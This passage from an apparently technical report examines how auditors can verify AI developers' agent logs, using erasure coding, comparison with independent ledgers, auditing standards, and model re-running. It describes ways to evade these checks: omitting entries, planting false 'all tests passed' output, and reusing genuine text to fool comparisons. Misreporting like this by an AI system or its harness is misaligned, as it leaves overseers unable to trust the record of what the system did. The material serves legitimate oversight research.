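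If the developer placed its own sentinels, it could keep only those million blocks, about 16 megabytes, and delete the rest of the two-gigabyte file. If it made its own tags, it could invent a block when a request arrived and compute a valid tag for it. An auditor therefore needs a published Merkle root, which fixes every piece without relying on a secret. The answers are then no longer very short, since the developer must send the pieces with their Merkle proofs.

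The secret shuffle would also fail, because a developer that encodes its own log knows which blocks belong to the same group. Curtmola, Khan and Burns (2008) point out in *Robust Remote Data Checking* that anyone who knows this can destroy data by deleting a few blocks from one group. In the two-gigabyte example, deleting 33 well-chosen blocks out of about 154 million would be enough, and random checks would almost never detect the loss. Curtmola and colleagues therefore have the client encode the data and hide the grouping from the server. If the developer does the encoding, the auditor has to sample each group separately or require the developer to interleave the groups.

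Hall-Andersen and colleagues consider dishonest encoding the most important difference between availability sampling and proofs of retrievability. An audit of an AI developer must protect against dishonest encoding, as a blockchain must, but it has one holder and one checker, as cloud storage does. The figure of 460 still applies, because it requires only that the developer fix the pieces before the auditor chooses among them at random.

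An audit would be closer to the original setting if an outside company stored the records. Juels and Kaliski suggest that one party's lawyers could check that an archive held by such a company matches a list of documents the other party submitted. The lawyers would receive the keys for verification but not for decryption, so they could confirm that the other party had preserved its files without reading them.

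### Possession and disclosure

If an auditor makes unpredictable requests after a developer commits to a log, and the developer answers them all, the auditor learns that the developer could almost certainly have rebuilt the log at that moment, but not whether the developer would hand over the rest.

A developer that knew in advance which pieces the auditor would request could keep only those. Ateniese and colleagues therefore choose the blocks with a fresh random key for every check. A developer could also delete the log the day after passing. Regular checks narrow the period in which an undetected deletion could have happened.

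Proof of possession is useful even without a promise of disclosure, because the developer can no longer credibly claim that it had already lost the records. Suppose a developer passes a sample on Monday. On Friday the auditor asks for a particular transcript, and the developer replies that a server migration destroyed the log a month earlier. Monday's answers are strong evidence against that claim. The developer could still have lost the log between Monday and Friday, but it would then have to explain the recent loss.

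Erasure coding also makes it harder for a developer to hide a small part of a log. If a log of 64 columns is coded into 128, the developer has to refuse to release at least 65 of them to hide one embarrassing transcript, which is much harder to pass off as a technical fault than refusing one or two.

An auditor that receives any 64 columns can read the whole log, including users' conversations. A developer might reasonably insist on providing fewer than 64. The auditor could then check that the developer has the log but could not rebuild it from the samples, and it would need a separate right to see particular records. Encrypting the log before coding it would avoid this conflict, but the auditor would then depend on the developer for the decryption keys.

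### What a failed request means

Developers can also fail to answer. On a blockchain, it is hard to assign blame for such a failure because nobody can tell whether the producer published late or the alarm was false. The *Primer on data availability checks* points out that the network therefore can't fairly punish either the producer or whoever raised the alarm. If false alarms go unpunished, attackers can flood the network with them, which is part of the reason each light client samples for itself.

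Assigning responsibility is easier when a single company has agreed to store the data and answer requests. Ateniese and colleagues treat a server's failure to answer as data loss. Juels and Kaliski propose that storage contracts include unannounced checks, in which a block counts as missing if the company can't read it within an agreed time, after allowing for network delays. Neither rule requires the client to prove why data is missing.

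An audit agreement could similarly require the developer to sign each commitment and answer requests by a deadline, perhaps within 24 hours. The auditor would sign a request naming the commitment, the positions of the pieces and the deadline, and file it with a neutral party such as a regulator, which would record the time. The developer would file its answer there too. After the deadline, the neutral party could check whether an answer had arrived and whether its pieces matched the Merkle root. With these records, the auditor could not invent a failure and the developer could not claim that its answer got lost. The developer could encrypt the pieces so that only the auditor could read them, and the auditor would reveal a piece to the neutral party only in a dispute.

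A missed deadline would then show that an identified company had not done what it agreed to do. It would not show why, because the auditor would receive no answer whether the company had refused, deleted the piece or had a disk fail. A late but valid answer would narrow the possible causes by proving that the piece still existed.

Some kinds of misconduct leave clearer evidence. If the developer signs an answer that doesn't match the Merkle root, the signed answer proves the fault. Hall-Andersen and colleagues note that bad encoding can also be proved if the producer has signed its commitment. If encoding the recovered data again gives a different commitment, the pieces and the signature together prove that the producer did not encode the data honestly. A lone auditor would again have to collect a full log's worth of pieces to prove this.

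When a request goes unanswered, the auditor's best next step is to ask for more pieces from the same codeword. If half of the codeword's pieces eventually arrive, the auditor can recover the missing one, and the failure has only caused a delay. If a disk has failed, the missing pieces should be the ones stored on it. An ordinary fault is a much less likely explanation if more than half the pieces stay missing from the codeword covering the day of an incident, while the days on either side are complete.

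## Omitted and false records, which availability sampling cannot detect

Availability sampling cannot reveal a record that a developer deleted before committing to its log. More broadly, Hall-Andersen and colleagues state that the method ensures that some data are available but guarantees nothing about their structure or contents.

Full nodes on a blockchain can check its contents against the ledger's rules and so detect an attempt to spend the same coin twice. A log of an AI agent's actions has no comparable rules. A log of 999 tool calls looks as valid as a log of 1,000, and an auditor needs information from outside the log to know which number is right.

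### Two histories that leave the same log

Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*. In their example, a firm uses an AI agent to email documents and claims that a person approves every external email. To make the claim checkable, they narrow it to emails with attachments that the agent sent outside the firm in March. Each email must have a grant, a permission that the firm's authorization server issues after a signed-in person approves the recipient and the attachment. An auditor can find the claim supported, contradicted or undecidable.

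In this model, the audited party (the agent and the team that runs it) writes its own log. The party may omit actions, but it never records an action it did not take. Independent writers, such as the gateway that carries the firm's email, are outside the party's control and accurately record whatever passes through them. A rule for reaching verdicts is sound if it never classifies a false claim as supported or a true claim as contradicted.

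The central lemma concerns two possible histories of the same month that leave identical records. If the claim is true in one history and false in the other, a sound rule must return "undecidable", because it gives the same verdict for identical records and either definite verdict would be wrong in one history.

Suppose the agent sent two emails in March, both with grants, and logged them. If it had also sent a third without a grant and left it out of the log, the log would be the same. An auditor who reads only the log therefore cannot confirm that every email had a grant. The same is true whenever the agent could have taken an unapproved action without changing any independent record that the auditor reads.

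Signatures, hash chains and outside checkpoints don't reveal the omission, because the audited party computes or submits them from the entries it chose to write. The unlogged email changes none of those entries, so every check succeeds in both histories. The checks can establish integrity, meaning that nobody has altered the entries since they were written, but not completeness. Zhao and colleagues do not discuss erasure coding, but their reasoning applies to it directly, because both histories produce the same coded pieces and the same Merkle root. The developer can therefore answer every request correctly in either history.

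A larger sample reduces ordinary sampling error, but it can't fix this. Even an auditor who downloaded the whole log would not learn whether the third email existed. The auditor might still think an omission unlikely, perhaps after interviewing staff, but that belief would have to rest on evidence from outside the log.

Refuting the claim is much easier than supporting it. In one of the paper's illustrations, the agent's chat interface logs a user's confirmation of an email, and the gateway logs its delivery, but the authorization server's complete log contains no grant for it. That one email contradicts the claim, no matter how many other records are missing. To support the claim, the auditor would have to match every delivered email to a grant and have evidence that no email could bypass the gateway.

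The logged confirmation does not verify the claim, because the agent's own software wrote it. If only the audited party records approvals, an auditor can't distinguish an entry for a real approval from a false one.

### Testing from the ledger and into the ledger

Financial auditors have long dealt with the same problem by testing records in two directions. *AS 1105*, a standard from the PCAOB, the US regulator of company auditors, distinguishes occurrence, meaning that the recorded transactions happened, from completeness, meaning that the accounts include every transaction they should. An auditor tests occurrence by picking an entry in the ledger and looking for evidence of the event behind it. According to guidance from the AUASB, Australia's auditing standard setter, the test for completeness starts with something that ought to be in the ledger, and the auditor then looks for its entry.

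*AS 2315*, the PCAOB's sampling standard, says that an auditor cannot detect omitted items by sampling the recorded ones. An auditor who suspects unrecorded sales might instead sample shipping documents, since goods that left the warehouse should have a matching sale. To find unrecorded purchases, the auditor would look at later payments. The AUASB guidance adds that doing more of a test helps only if the test addresses the risk in question, so making more random requests would not resolve a suspicion that records were omitted.

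For an agent's log, an occurrence test would check whether a logged tool call left a trace at a gateway, while a completeness test would check whether a tool call in the gateway's record appears in the log. The METR investigators ran a completeness test when they checked 100 board messages against OpenAI's transcripts. The board was a separate source from the transcripts, but it was not independent because it was on OpenAI's own systems.

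In an example from *AS 2315*, an auditor who can tolerate a 5% error rate finds no errors in 60 items, so the risk that the true rate is higher may be acceptably low. If 5% of the population were wrong, 60 random items would all be correct only 4.6% of the time. An auditor who finds log entries for all 60 records in a random sample from the gateway can therefore be about 95% confident that the log is missing less than 5% of the gateway's records.

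Even then, thousands of entries could be missing from a large log. But if both records contain the time, the recipient and a fingerprint of the content, a computer could compare them in full. Sampling would then save little, because checking another entry takes almost no extra work. *AS 1105* lists effective automation among the circumstances in which an auditor might examine every item.

Standard setters are giving completeness more prominence. In August 2026 the IAASB (2026), which writes the international auditing standards, proposed revising its rules on evidence. According to AUASB's *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), auditors would have to evaluate the reliability of information rather than just consider it. The proposal lists completeness as an attribute of reliability, with accuracy, authenticity, absence of bias and credibility.

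### How far an auditor can trust a second writer

Testing whether a log is complete requires a second record of the same events, kept by a party outside the audited party's control. Zhao and colleagues recommend naming such a party for every class of consequential action and routinely comparing the two records. In their example, the agent's signed log passes verification and lists three external emails with attachments, but the gateway's record lists four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the extra email outside its logged path, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the account. Finding the cause takes further evidence.

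The paper uses a case invented for teaching. It does not test the method, but it cites an experiment in which an outside log detected omissions that a hash chain missed. How far the paper's proofs apply to a real developer depends on their assumptions.

METR found false tool calls, so the assumption that the audited party never fabricates an action is too generous. Dropping this assumption does not weaken the argument against relying on the party's own log, because fabrication only adds to the histories that could have produced the same records. But it does make claims harder to refute. An entry in the agent's log would no longer prove that the agent acted, so the auditor would need the second writer's evidence for that too.

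Errors by a second writer can mislead the auditor in either direction. If the gateway loses its record of an email that the agent also left out, the auditor may wrongly find the claim supported. If the authorization server loses a grant, an approved email looks unauthorized, and the auditor may wrongly find the claim contradicted. Zhao and colleagues avoid the latter error by requiring a complete grant log for the relevant period. When a storage migration wipes an hour of the log, they treat an email from that hour as undecidable.

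Independence is the hardest assumption to meet in an audit of a whole company. In the model, other teams at the same firm may run the gateway and the authorization server. This is reasonable if the worry is an unreliable agent or a careless team, but management could order every team to delete its record of the same event. Under the AUASB guidance, confirmations may be less reliable when they come from a party related to the company. *AS 1105* gives preference to evidence from independent sources and evidence the auditor obtains directly. If the company passes on an outsider's electronic records, the auditor should test whether the company has modified them or test its controls over handling them. An auditor of an AI developer would do better to get the second record directly from whoever wrote it.

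Several outsiders could keep a second record of a developer's activity. A cloud company may log the traffic it carries, customers may keep the replies they receive, and a website may log an agent's visits. Hugging Face's server logs, for instance, could help an investigator check OpenAI's account of what its agents did there. But a customer's copies cover only that customer's conversations, and an internal test on the developer's own machines may leave no trace anywhere else. An auditor might have to install a recording system before such a test begins. A second record is also another store of private data, so Zhao and colleagues want it to hold only the fields needed for the check, with limits on access and retention.

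### How many records an auditor must read to find a false one

A completeness test can reveal omitted records but not false ones, because false records are present in the log. Erasure coding does not make false records easier to find, since the developer computes the redundant pieces from the false version. The auditor therefore has to read the records to find them.

If a million records include 100 false ones, an auditor must randomly sample about 29,500 records to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the false ones. If a developer were instead withholding a record from a log that a Reed-Solomon code had doubled in size, sampling five pieces would be enough to reveal missing data with the same probability. The next table shows how the required sample size depends on the number of false records.

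| False records in a million | Records to read for a 95% chance of finding one | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 950,000 | 990,000 |
| 10 | about 259,000 | about 369,000 |
| 100 | about 29,500 | about 45,000 |
| 1,000 | about 2,990 | about 4,600 |
| 10,000 | 299 | 459 |

Widespread falsification is easy to find by reading a random sample of records. If 7% of a large set of transcripts contain false tool calls, about the share that METR estimated, reading about 40 gives a 95% chance of finding one. A developer hiding a particular incident would probably need to falsify far fewer records. Reading a record also takes much more work than checking that a piece matches a Merkle root. If each record were a transcript of a million tokens, a sample of 29,500 would contain nearly 30 billion tokens.

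The figures in the table assume that the auditor recognizes every false record it reads. If it recognizes only half, the sample needed when 100 records are false doubles to about 59,000. If it has an independent 2% chance of recognizing each one, reading all million records would still give only an 87% chance of finding at least one. These chances may not be independent, because a developer could use the same convincing method to falsify all 100. *AS 2315* classifies failure to recognize false records as nonsampling risk, and notes that it can make a procedure ineffective even if the auditor examines every item.

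False records are much easier to recognize when a second system also records the event. If the log and the email gateway's record list different recipients for the same email, at least one of them is wrong. To check a model's stored reply, the auditor could re-run the model on the same request, as Alves and colleagues propose. Neither check would expose a false explanation of why an agent acted, because there is no second record of the reason.

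An auditor can also concentrate on the records most likely to be false. If all 100 false records are among the 10,000 from the day of an incident, a random sample of fewer than 300 from that day gives the same 95% chance. *AS 1105* allows auditors to pick out suspicious or unusual items but does not let them project the results to the whole population, so the auditor could not use that day's sample to draw conclusions about the rest of the month.

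Committing to the log does at least stop a dishonest developer from quietly correcting its false records once contrary evidence appears.

### Counting a missing record as the worst case

Auditors also need a rule for what to conclude when the developer doesn't produce a record they selected. Election auditors face this problem with paper ballots. In a risk-limiting audit, they examine randomly chosen ballots until they either have strong evidence that the reported winner won or move to a full hand count. They find each ballot through a manifest, which lists the containers and how many ballots each one holds. A random number might point to the 142nd ballot in the 89th container, but the auditors might find only 140 ballots there.

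Bañuelos and Stark (2012), in *Limiting Risk by Turning Manifest Phantoms into Evil Zombies*, propose that auditors treat a ballot they cannot find as showing whatever would most weaken the evidence for the reported winner. If they are comparing paper ballots with the voting machine's record of each one, they assume that the machine overstated the winner's margin by two votes, the largest overstatement possible on one ballot. If they are only reading the paper ballots, they count the missing ballot as a vote for every losing candidate.

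The rule also covers ballots that the manifest leaves out, provided the auditors have an upper limit on the number cast. Suppose the manifest lists 22,371 ballots and officials are sure that no more than 24,000 were cast. The auditors draw numbers from 1 to 24,000 and treat any number above 22,371 as a worst-case ballot. Bañuelos and Stark prove that it is enough to assume the worst about the missing ballots that are drawn, so the auditors don't need to subtract all 1,629 possible missing ballots from the winner's margin.

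Each unlisted ballot can be treated as if it were in one of the places where the auditors would look and find nothing. Every real ballot then has the correct chance of selection. The auditors can't read the ballots they fail to find, but they count an imaginary ballot in place of each one, and no real ballot could weaken the evidence more than the imaginary one does. If the reported winner lost, the audit is therefore at least as likely to lead to a full count as it would have been with an accurate manifest.

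Later work on elections has adopted the rule. *MERGE* (2024), a scheme for voting in person at remote locations, uses it for paper ballots that are delayed or lost in the mail. *Doing More With Less* (2025) also considers ballots that are selected for the audit but cannot be found. Under its procedure, officials commit to the machine's record of every ballot before the audit starts, much as a developer would commit to a log.

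Financial auditors apply a similar rule. XRB's *International Standard on Auditing (New Zealand) 530, Audit Sampling* (2026) requires an auditor to count a selected item as an error if they can't test it, for instance because the documents are lost, and have no suitable alternative test. *AS 2315* ordinarily requires the same in tests of a company's controls. In tests of account balances, the auditor may leave the item unexamined if treating it as wrong would not change the conclusion. The auditor should also consider whether the reason the item couldn't be examined suggests fraud or casts doubt on management's integrity.

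Suppose an AI developer claims that at least 95% of its agents' external actions had approval, when the true figure is 90%. An auditor who draws 60 entries should expect about six unapproved actions. If the auditor replaced every entry the developer failed to produce, the developer could withhold all the unapproved ones and leave the auditor with 60 clean entries, the result that *AS 2315* treats as reassuring. The worst-case rule would remove this advantage by counting each missing entry as an unapproved action.

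The worst-case rule, which counts every unreadable entry as an error, is harsh on honest developers that lose records. If every action had approval but 1% of the entries were unreadable, a sample of 60 would include two or more unreadable entries 12% of the time. *AS 2315* gives two errors in 60 as a possible reason to conclude that the risk of an error rate above 5% is too high. Since erasure coding would usually let an honest developer rebuild a lost entry, the auditor could apply the rule only to entries that the developer fails to rebuild by a deadline.

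Zhao and colleagues seem to disagree with the rule, since they say it would be an error to report a violation because a log was lost. They also leave open who should bear the uncertainty when a record doesn't show what happened. The two positions are compatible if the auditor uses the worst case only to decide whether to accept the developer's claim. Six missing entries would justify refusing to certify that 95% of actions had approval, but they would not prove that six unapproved actions took place. Election auditors can settle the matter with a full hand count, but it may be impossible to recover a developer's lost records.

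The rule also works better for counts than for severity. One ballot can change a margin by at most two votes, but one missing transcript could conceal a trivial mistake or a major attack. If auditors assumed the worst about it, they could almost never accept a claim that there were no serious incidents. For such claims, they would have to investigate each missing transcript individually.

To account for omitted records, an auditor needs an upper limit on the number of events from a source other than the developer. Bañuelos and Stark doubt that any method could help without a limit on the number of ballots. Election officials can get that limit by counting signatures in the poll books. For an agent's external actions, a gateway run by another company might supply a count. If it counted a million actions and the log listed 970,000, the auditor would draw from the full million and treat any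 draw missing from the log as unapproved, which would be 3% of draws on average. A developer's claim of 95% approval would then hold only if at most another 2% of the million actions were unapproved.

An outsider that supplies only a total learns much less about users than one that keeps copies of their messages. But the developer and the outsider would have to count the same thing, which is harder with agents' actions than with ballots because one tool call can cause several network requests. A developer could also add invented entries until its log reached the outsider's total. Bañuelos and Stark rely on a separate check that nobody has added or substituted ballots, and call an audit without good evidence of an accurate paper trail "mere theater". An auditor of an AI developer would have to check a sample of logged events against evidence that they took place.

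## Experiments on whether AI records are complete and true

Comparing an agent's log with a second record of the same events should reveal what the log leaves out. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Hearsay* by running five coding harnesses (aider, cline, opencode, SWE-agent and mini-swe-agent) on fourteen programming tasks. Eight recreate faults from real production incidents, and six come from SWE-bench Verified, a public collection of software bugs. Each harness attempted each task twice, with a limit of seven minutes per attempt. Claude Sonnet 5 drove the first 140 runs, DeepSeek V4 Pro drove another 140, and GPT-5.5 then drove 84 on three of the harnesses.

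In every run, the harness wrote its own log, as it would in ordinary use. The researchers ran the harness in an isolated sandbox, which kept a separate ledger at two points the harness could not avoid. The sandbox logged every message between the harness and the model, as well as every process the harness started and every file it changed.

### Logs that were false when written

Dai and colleagues first modified aider so that it falsified its log during the run. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a false passage, attributed to the model, claiming that every test had passed. The log had a hash chain, in which each entry carries a fingerprint of the one before. The chain verified on all 28 false logs, as expected from the proof that self-written logs cannot show completeness, but comparing the logs with the ledger exposed all 28.

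Hash chains and Merkle roots are much better at detecting changes made after an entry is in the log. *Agent Flight Recorder* detected every edit, deletion and reordering tried on a log of 10,000 events, and added only about 48 microseconds per event. However, its stated goals explicitly exclude completeness.

Dai and colleagues also used language models to examine the source code of sixteen agent frameworks. None kept a log that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three kept an append-only log of their own, and thirteen had nothing comparable. The models cited a file and line for each verdict, and models from two companies agreed on fifteen of the sixteen. People rechecked only the disputed verdict and sided with the model that had found no such log. The sample excludes products without public source code, so it gives no information about the logging systems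 inside AI companies.

One of the unmodified harnesses, SWE-agent, was already omitting log entries. It accepts one tool call at a time. When GPT-5.5 sent several in one reply, SWE-agent rejected the reply and asked for a single call, but saved neither the reply nor the rejection. It did the same when a call included an argument it didn't recognize. Its logs omitted 37 of the 412 tool calls that the model sent (9%), and 19 of 28 runs were missing at least one.

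Those logs contained nothing false and no sign of a gap. An auditor who drew 60 calls at random from the ledger and looked for each one in the logs would have a more than 99% chance of finding at least one missing. SWE-agent did not carry out the calls it rejected, so their absence would do little harm to an investigation of what the agent did, but an investigator would miss part of what the model had tried to do.

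### What a careful reader notices

The logs help identify what went wrong. Three AI models correctly named the fault in 74% to 91% of cases when given the logs from the first 140 runs, compared with at most 17% when given only the finished code.

They were much worse at noticing that a log had changed. For this test, Dai and colleagues copied 115 logs and removed, rewrote or added one entry in each copy. They refined their method until a model that saw both versions side by side could not reliably pick out the altered one. Each reader then saw one version at a time. Twenty people did the same exercise, with three people judging each log and the majority deciding.

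| Reader | Altered logs called altered | Unaltered logs called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Human panel | 37% | 10% |

Dai and colleagues treat Claude as the best detector, although it found only about half of the alterations. Gemini found more, but also flagged two in five unaltered logs as altered, which would make its warnings hard to act on.

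Omissions were even harder to detect. When asked directly whether aider's logs were faithful accounts of the runs, Claude rejected 7 of the 14 logs that lacked a reply, but also 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek rejected 8 of the 14 incomplete logs and 11 of 14 honest ones, so neither model could tell the two groups apart. Newer models may be better at spotting inconsistencies, but some omissions don't create any.

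The models also overrated their evidence. Dai and colleagues asked them to support their answers with quotations and to label which quotations rested on more than the agent's own words. The share of quotations the models labeled this way was 18 to 55 percentage points higher than the share a mechanical check found. An investigation like METR's, in which AI agents did most of the reading, could therefore reach a correct conclusion while overstating how well the transcripts support it.

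### Comparing the log with the ledger

The mechanical comparison works in both directions, like a financial auditor's tests for completeness and occurrence. Searching the log for every ledger entry reveals omissions, and searching the ledger for every log entry reveals fabricated and rewritten entries. Each log format needs 15 to 26 lines of code to divide the file into entries, plus exemptions for text that the harness legitimately adds.

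The researchers developed these rules on the Claude runs, then tested them on altered logs from the held-out DeepSeek runs, reading one log at a time as an auditor would. They fixed every rule and exemption for the GPT-5.5 runs before the first of those runs began.

| | Held-out DeepSeek runs | GPT-5.5 runs, rules fixed beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions found | 43 of 44 | 29 of 30 |
| Rewrites found | 28 of 28 | 16 of 17 |
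| Fabrications found | 38 of 43 | 19 of 19 |
| All alterations found | 109 of 115 | 64 of 66 |
| Unaltered logs flagged for added or changed entries | 1 of 115 (37 with only the exemptions named beforehand) | 0 of 84 |

Most of the false alarms on the DeepSeek runs occurred because a harness often logs the output of its last tool call without sending it back to the model, so the record of messages has no matching entry. The researchers extended their exemptions to cover this case, which reduced the false alarms from 37 to 1, but they did so after reading the logs.

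The GPT-5.5 test avoids that problem and is the better evidence. The omission check reported missing entries in 15 of the 84 unaltered logs, but all of these were tool calls that SWE-agent had really dropped. Dai and colleagues later ran the other two harnesses under the same fixed rules and found 52 of 56 alterations, again with no false alarms about added or changed entries in 56 unaltered logs. The check also flagged all 199 unaltered logs that the researchers compared with ledgers from the wrong runs, so lax rules do not explain the lack of false alarms.

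The true false-alarm rate could still be about 2% even though there were no false alarms in 140 logs. The 140 runs also repeat the same fourteen tasks, so they are weaker evidence than 140 unrelated logs. At a 2% rate, a developer with a million logs would have 20,000 false alarms to investigate.

Dai and colleagues also gave a model the rules, the exemptions and the ledger, and asked it to add 100 false entries that would escape detection. All 65 attempts that used new text failed. The other 35 repeated genuine text from the log, and all succeeded because the check tested only whether the ledger contained the same text. A stricter version, which in most cases lets each ledger entry support only one log entry, caught all 50 attempts in the second round. It also flagged 2 of 21 unaltered logs from cline.

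A harness could show the model the same false output that it writes to its log, and that output would then also enter the ledger. The researchers tested this by changing the output of failed tests to show a pass before either the model or the log received it. The ledger still received the exit code, a number that indicates whether a program succeeded or failed, directly from the process that ran the test. The exit code revealed the false output in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide, with no false alarms in 14 comparison runs.

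### Who controls the ledger

All these results depend on the sandbox operator being honest. An operator who rewrote the ledger to match a false log would pass every comparison. The model provider's own copies of requests and replies give some protection against this. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 model calls in the 84 GPT-5.5 runs, and every one matched the ledger byte for byte. For the two harnesses added later, the provider returned copies of only 426 of 584 calls, all of which matched.

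An AI developer under audit would often be both the operator and the model provider, so an outside party would still have to hold one of the records.

The ledger also omits the output of the last tool call in a run, recording only its exit code. The one rewrite that the checks missed in the 84 GPT-5.5 runs was in such an output. The comparison also skips the prompts that the harness writes, so it could miss a false entry there. The tasks lasted seven minutes at most, while the agents in the OpenAI incident were active for days. In longer runs, the harness and the ledger would have more chances to differ for innocent reasons.

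Storage would not be a serious obstacle. For the 84 GPT-5.5 runs, the ledger needed to be only 8% larger than the logs it checked, although the researchers' version was nearly three times their size because it kept duplicates.

### Records lost by accident

Logging systems also lose entries through ordinary faults. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) describes a prototype that approves or refuses an agent's actions and logs each step. The log was complete in the main tests, which ran one case at a time, but it silently lost entries when several processes wrote to it at once.

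| Processes writing at once | Entries lost |
|---|---|
| 2 | 9.66% |
| 4 | 21.93% |
| 8 | 31.32% |

Jing fixed this by making the processes take turns and wait until each entry was on the disk. Losses fell to zero in five repetitions at each level, but each write took about 4.5 times as long. These rates come from one prototype on one machine, and a mature logging system should do far better. They still show how a log can pass a test with one agent but fail when many run together.

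Crashes can also erase log entries that a program has already reported as saved, because an operating system normally holds new data in memory for a while before writing it to disk. Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, measured how much preventing this slows a system. A prototype that logged decisions about AI requests handled about 27,000 requests per second when it left the data in memory, and about 242 when it waited for the disk each time. The median delay rose from 0.14 to 16 milliseconds.

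Beshane did not measure how many entries a crash destroys, but at the faster rate, one second of unsaved entries would be about 27,000. In the *Hearsay* experiment, Dai and colleagues found that 14 of 365 unaltered logs were incomplete because the run crashed or reached its time limit before the harness had written the end of the log.

Beshane's prototype numbers its log entries and will not restart from a log with a gap in the numbering. But if a crash destroys only the newest entries, the remaining numbers are still consecutive. The prototype therefore gives the requester a signed receipt stating whether the entry had reached the disk. A customer who keeps the receipt can later demand the entry, so these receipts could serve as a second record of what the log should contain.

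Erasure coding cannot restore these entries, because they disappear before the developer encodes anything. In a comparison with a second record, a 10% loss from a software fault also looks the same as deliberate deletion. An auditor could measure the fault by sending a known number of harmless test actions through the developer's logging system at normal load and counting the resulting entries. If the system loses one in a thousand, it would be hard to attribute a loss of one in ten to the fault.

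### Running the model again

An entry can appear in both the log and the developer's other records and still be false. An auditor can test a model's logged replies by drawing requests from the log at random, running the committed model on them again and comparing the results. Alves and colleagues' scheme compares them byte for byte, which requires repeated runs to produce exactly the same output, and most AI systems don't do that.

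Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the total. With three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 twice gives 1,000, because rounding removes each 4. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,008 then rounds to 1,010. When a server runs a model, the order of addition depends on the chip, the software and how many other requests the server is handling. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a model ran the same prompt 1,000 times and produced 80 different outputs, even though its settings always selected the most likely token.

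A tiny difference can change one token, and every token after it may then change too. Karvonen and colleagues avoid this by feeding the logged reply into the model and checking, at each position, which token the model would have chosen next. This also takes less computing time than writing a new reply, because the model can process all the positions at once.

Models usually choose tokens partly at random, but the random numbers come from a starting value called a seed. If the developer logs the seed, the auditor can reproduce them. The model gives each possible token t a score ℓ(t). The software adds random noise g(t), multiplied by a setting called the temperature, T, and picks the token with the highest total. If the auditor's run favors token a but the log contains token b, the discrepancy at that position is

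(ℓ(a) + T × g(a)) − (ℓ(b) + T × g(b))

The discrepancy is zero if the tokens match. It is small if two tokens were nearly tied and rounding changed which one was chosen, and large if the logged token was never close to being chosen. The auditor limits the effect of extreme values, averages the discrepancies over many tokens and compares the average with results from honest runs. In the experiments, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly.

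Karvonen and colleagues tested the method on three open models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, using 2,000 prompts and about a million tokens for each setup. The honest setups used different chips, software or ways of dividing the work. In the faulty ones, the researchers stored the model's numbers at lower precision, changed the temperature slightly or used the wrong seed.

With 300 tokens, the method distinguished a model compressed to 4-bit numbers from the honest model almost perfectly, even with false alarm rates limited to 1%. Lower precision in the model's working memory typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. On the largest model, the standard score could reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 when the auditor and the provider used the same setup, but not when the honest runs came from several kinds of chip.

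Deciding which differences are honest is partly a matter of judgment. One widely used software package changed the largest model's output about as much as the lower-precision memory did, and Karvonen and colleagues left it out of their main comparison. An audit agreement would have to name the permitted software and chips in advance, or a developer could blame a false record on its setup.

Without the seed, the auditor can check only whether a reply was plausible for the model. Karvonen and colleagues defeated such a check by adjusting the temperature of a compressed model until its average score looked normal. Checks that used the seed still detected the change.

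The tests used misconfigured models and did not include rewritten transcripts. A rewritten reply should be easier to detect, since a known seed usually leaves only two or three plausible tokens at any position where the runs differ. But changing one word in a long reply might barely affect the average, so an auditor should also look at the largest discrepancies.

### Fingerprints, proofs and exact replay

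Developers could also store a fingerprint of a model's activations, the internal values it computes while processing text. TOPLOC, a 2025 method, records the 128 largest activations in the model's final layer. Karvonen and colleagues' version compresses all of that layer's activations into a few numbers, and it needed only two tokens to detect a 4-bit model. In the hardest comparison, it matched TOPLOC's accuracy with 7.25 bytes per token instead of 32.

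However, activation fingerprints are a poor defense against false records, because they show that the model processed a text but not that it wrote it. A developer could invent a harmless reply, run it through the real model and store the genuine fingerprints with it. An auditor who suspects falsification would need the check that uses the seed.

Re-running replies costs little. Karvonen and colleagues say generating text costs a few dollars per million tokens. If 1% of a developer's replies were false, a random sample of 299 would have a 95% chance of including at least one false reply. At 500 tokens each, re-running the sample would take about 150,000 tokens and cost roughly a dollar. Long agent transcripts would cost much more, and a short reply might not contain enough tokens to reveal a subtle change.

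Access is a greater obstacle than cost, because the auditor needs the model's weights (the numbers produced by training), which commercial developers guard closely. The auditor might have to work on the developer's premises and confirm that the weights match a fingerprint the developer published earlier.

A cryptographic proof of the computation would let an auditor check a reply without seeing the weights, but producing one is slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that takes 803 seconds to prove the computation for a single token from a model with 13 billion parameters. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reduces the work by committing to the whole computation and proving only a random sample of its parts, for models of up to 70 billion parameters.

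This has the same weakness as sampling without erasure coding. In one setting with the largest model, an audit would have a 3 in 161 (1.9%) chance of catching a single false part. To deter cheating, the penalty would have to be about 54 times what the cheater gained, or 537 times if auditors checked only a tenth of the computations. Falsifying one part saves little computing, and replacing a long stretch would be easier to catch, but a developer trying to hide one embarrassing result might not care about saving computing.

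Training is sometimes easier to repeat exactly. *ReplayAudit* (2026) checks records of fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further. In one test, the researchers fine-tuned a model with 7 billion parameters for 100 steps and saved its state every five steps. They planted two false reports and one skipped update, and an independent audit rejected the run after replaying a sample of it. They also replayed 2,100 steps across models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, and the results were identical to the last bit.

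The three planted faults fell in three of the run's 20 five-step intervals, so an auditor who replayed five intervals at random would have a 60% chance of including at least one fault. *ReplayAudit* tries to improve on those odds by favoring steps whose logged measurements look unusual. In its tests, this method flagged altered learning rates more consistently than skipped updates.

### Results signed by secure hardware

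Secure hardware can sign a result as the model produces it, so nobody can alter it unnoticed on the way to the log. Some processors can run a program in a protected area that even the machine's owner can't read or change. In a process called remote attestation, the processor signs a fingerprint of the program and its settings with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. An outsider can then check that the fingerprint belongs to an approved version.

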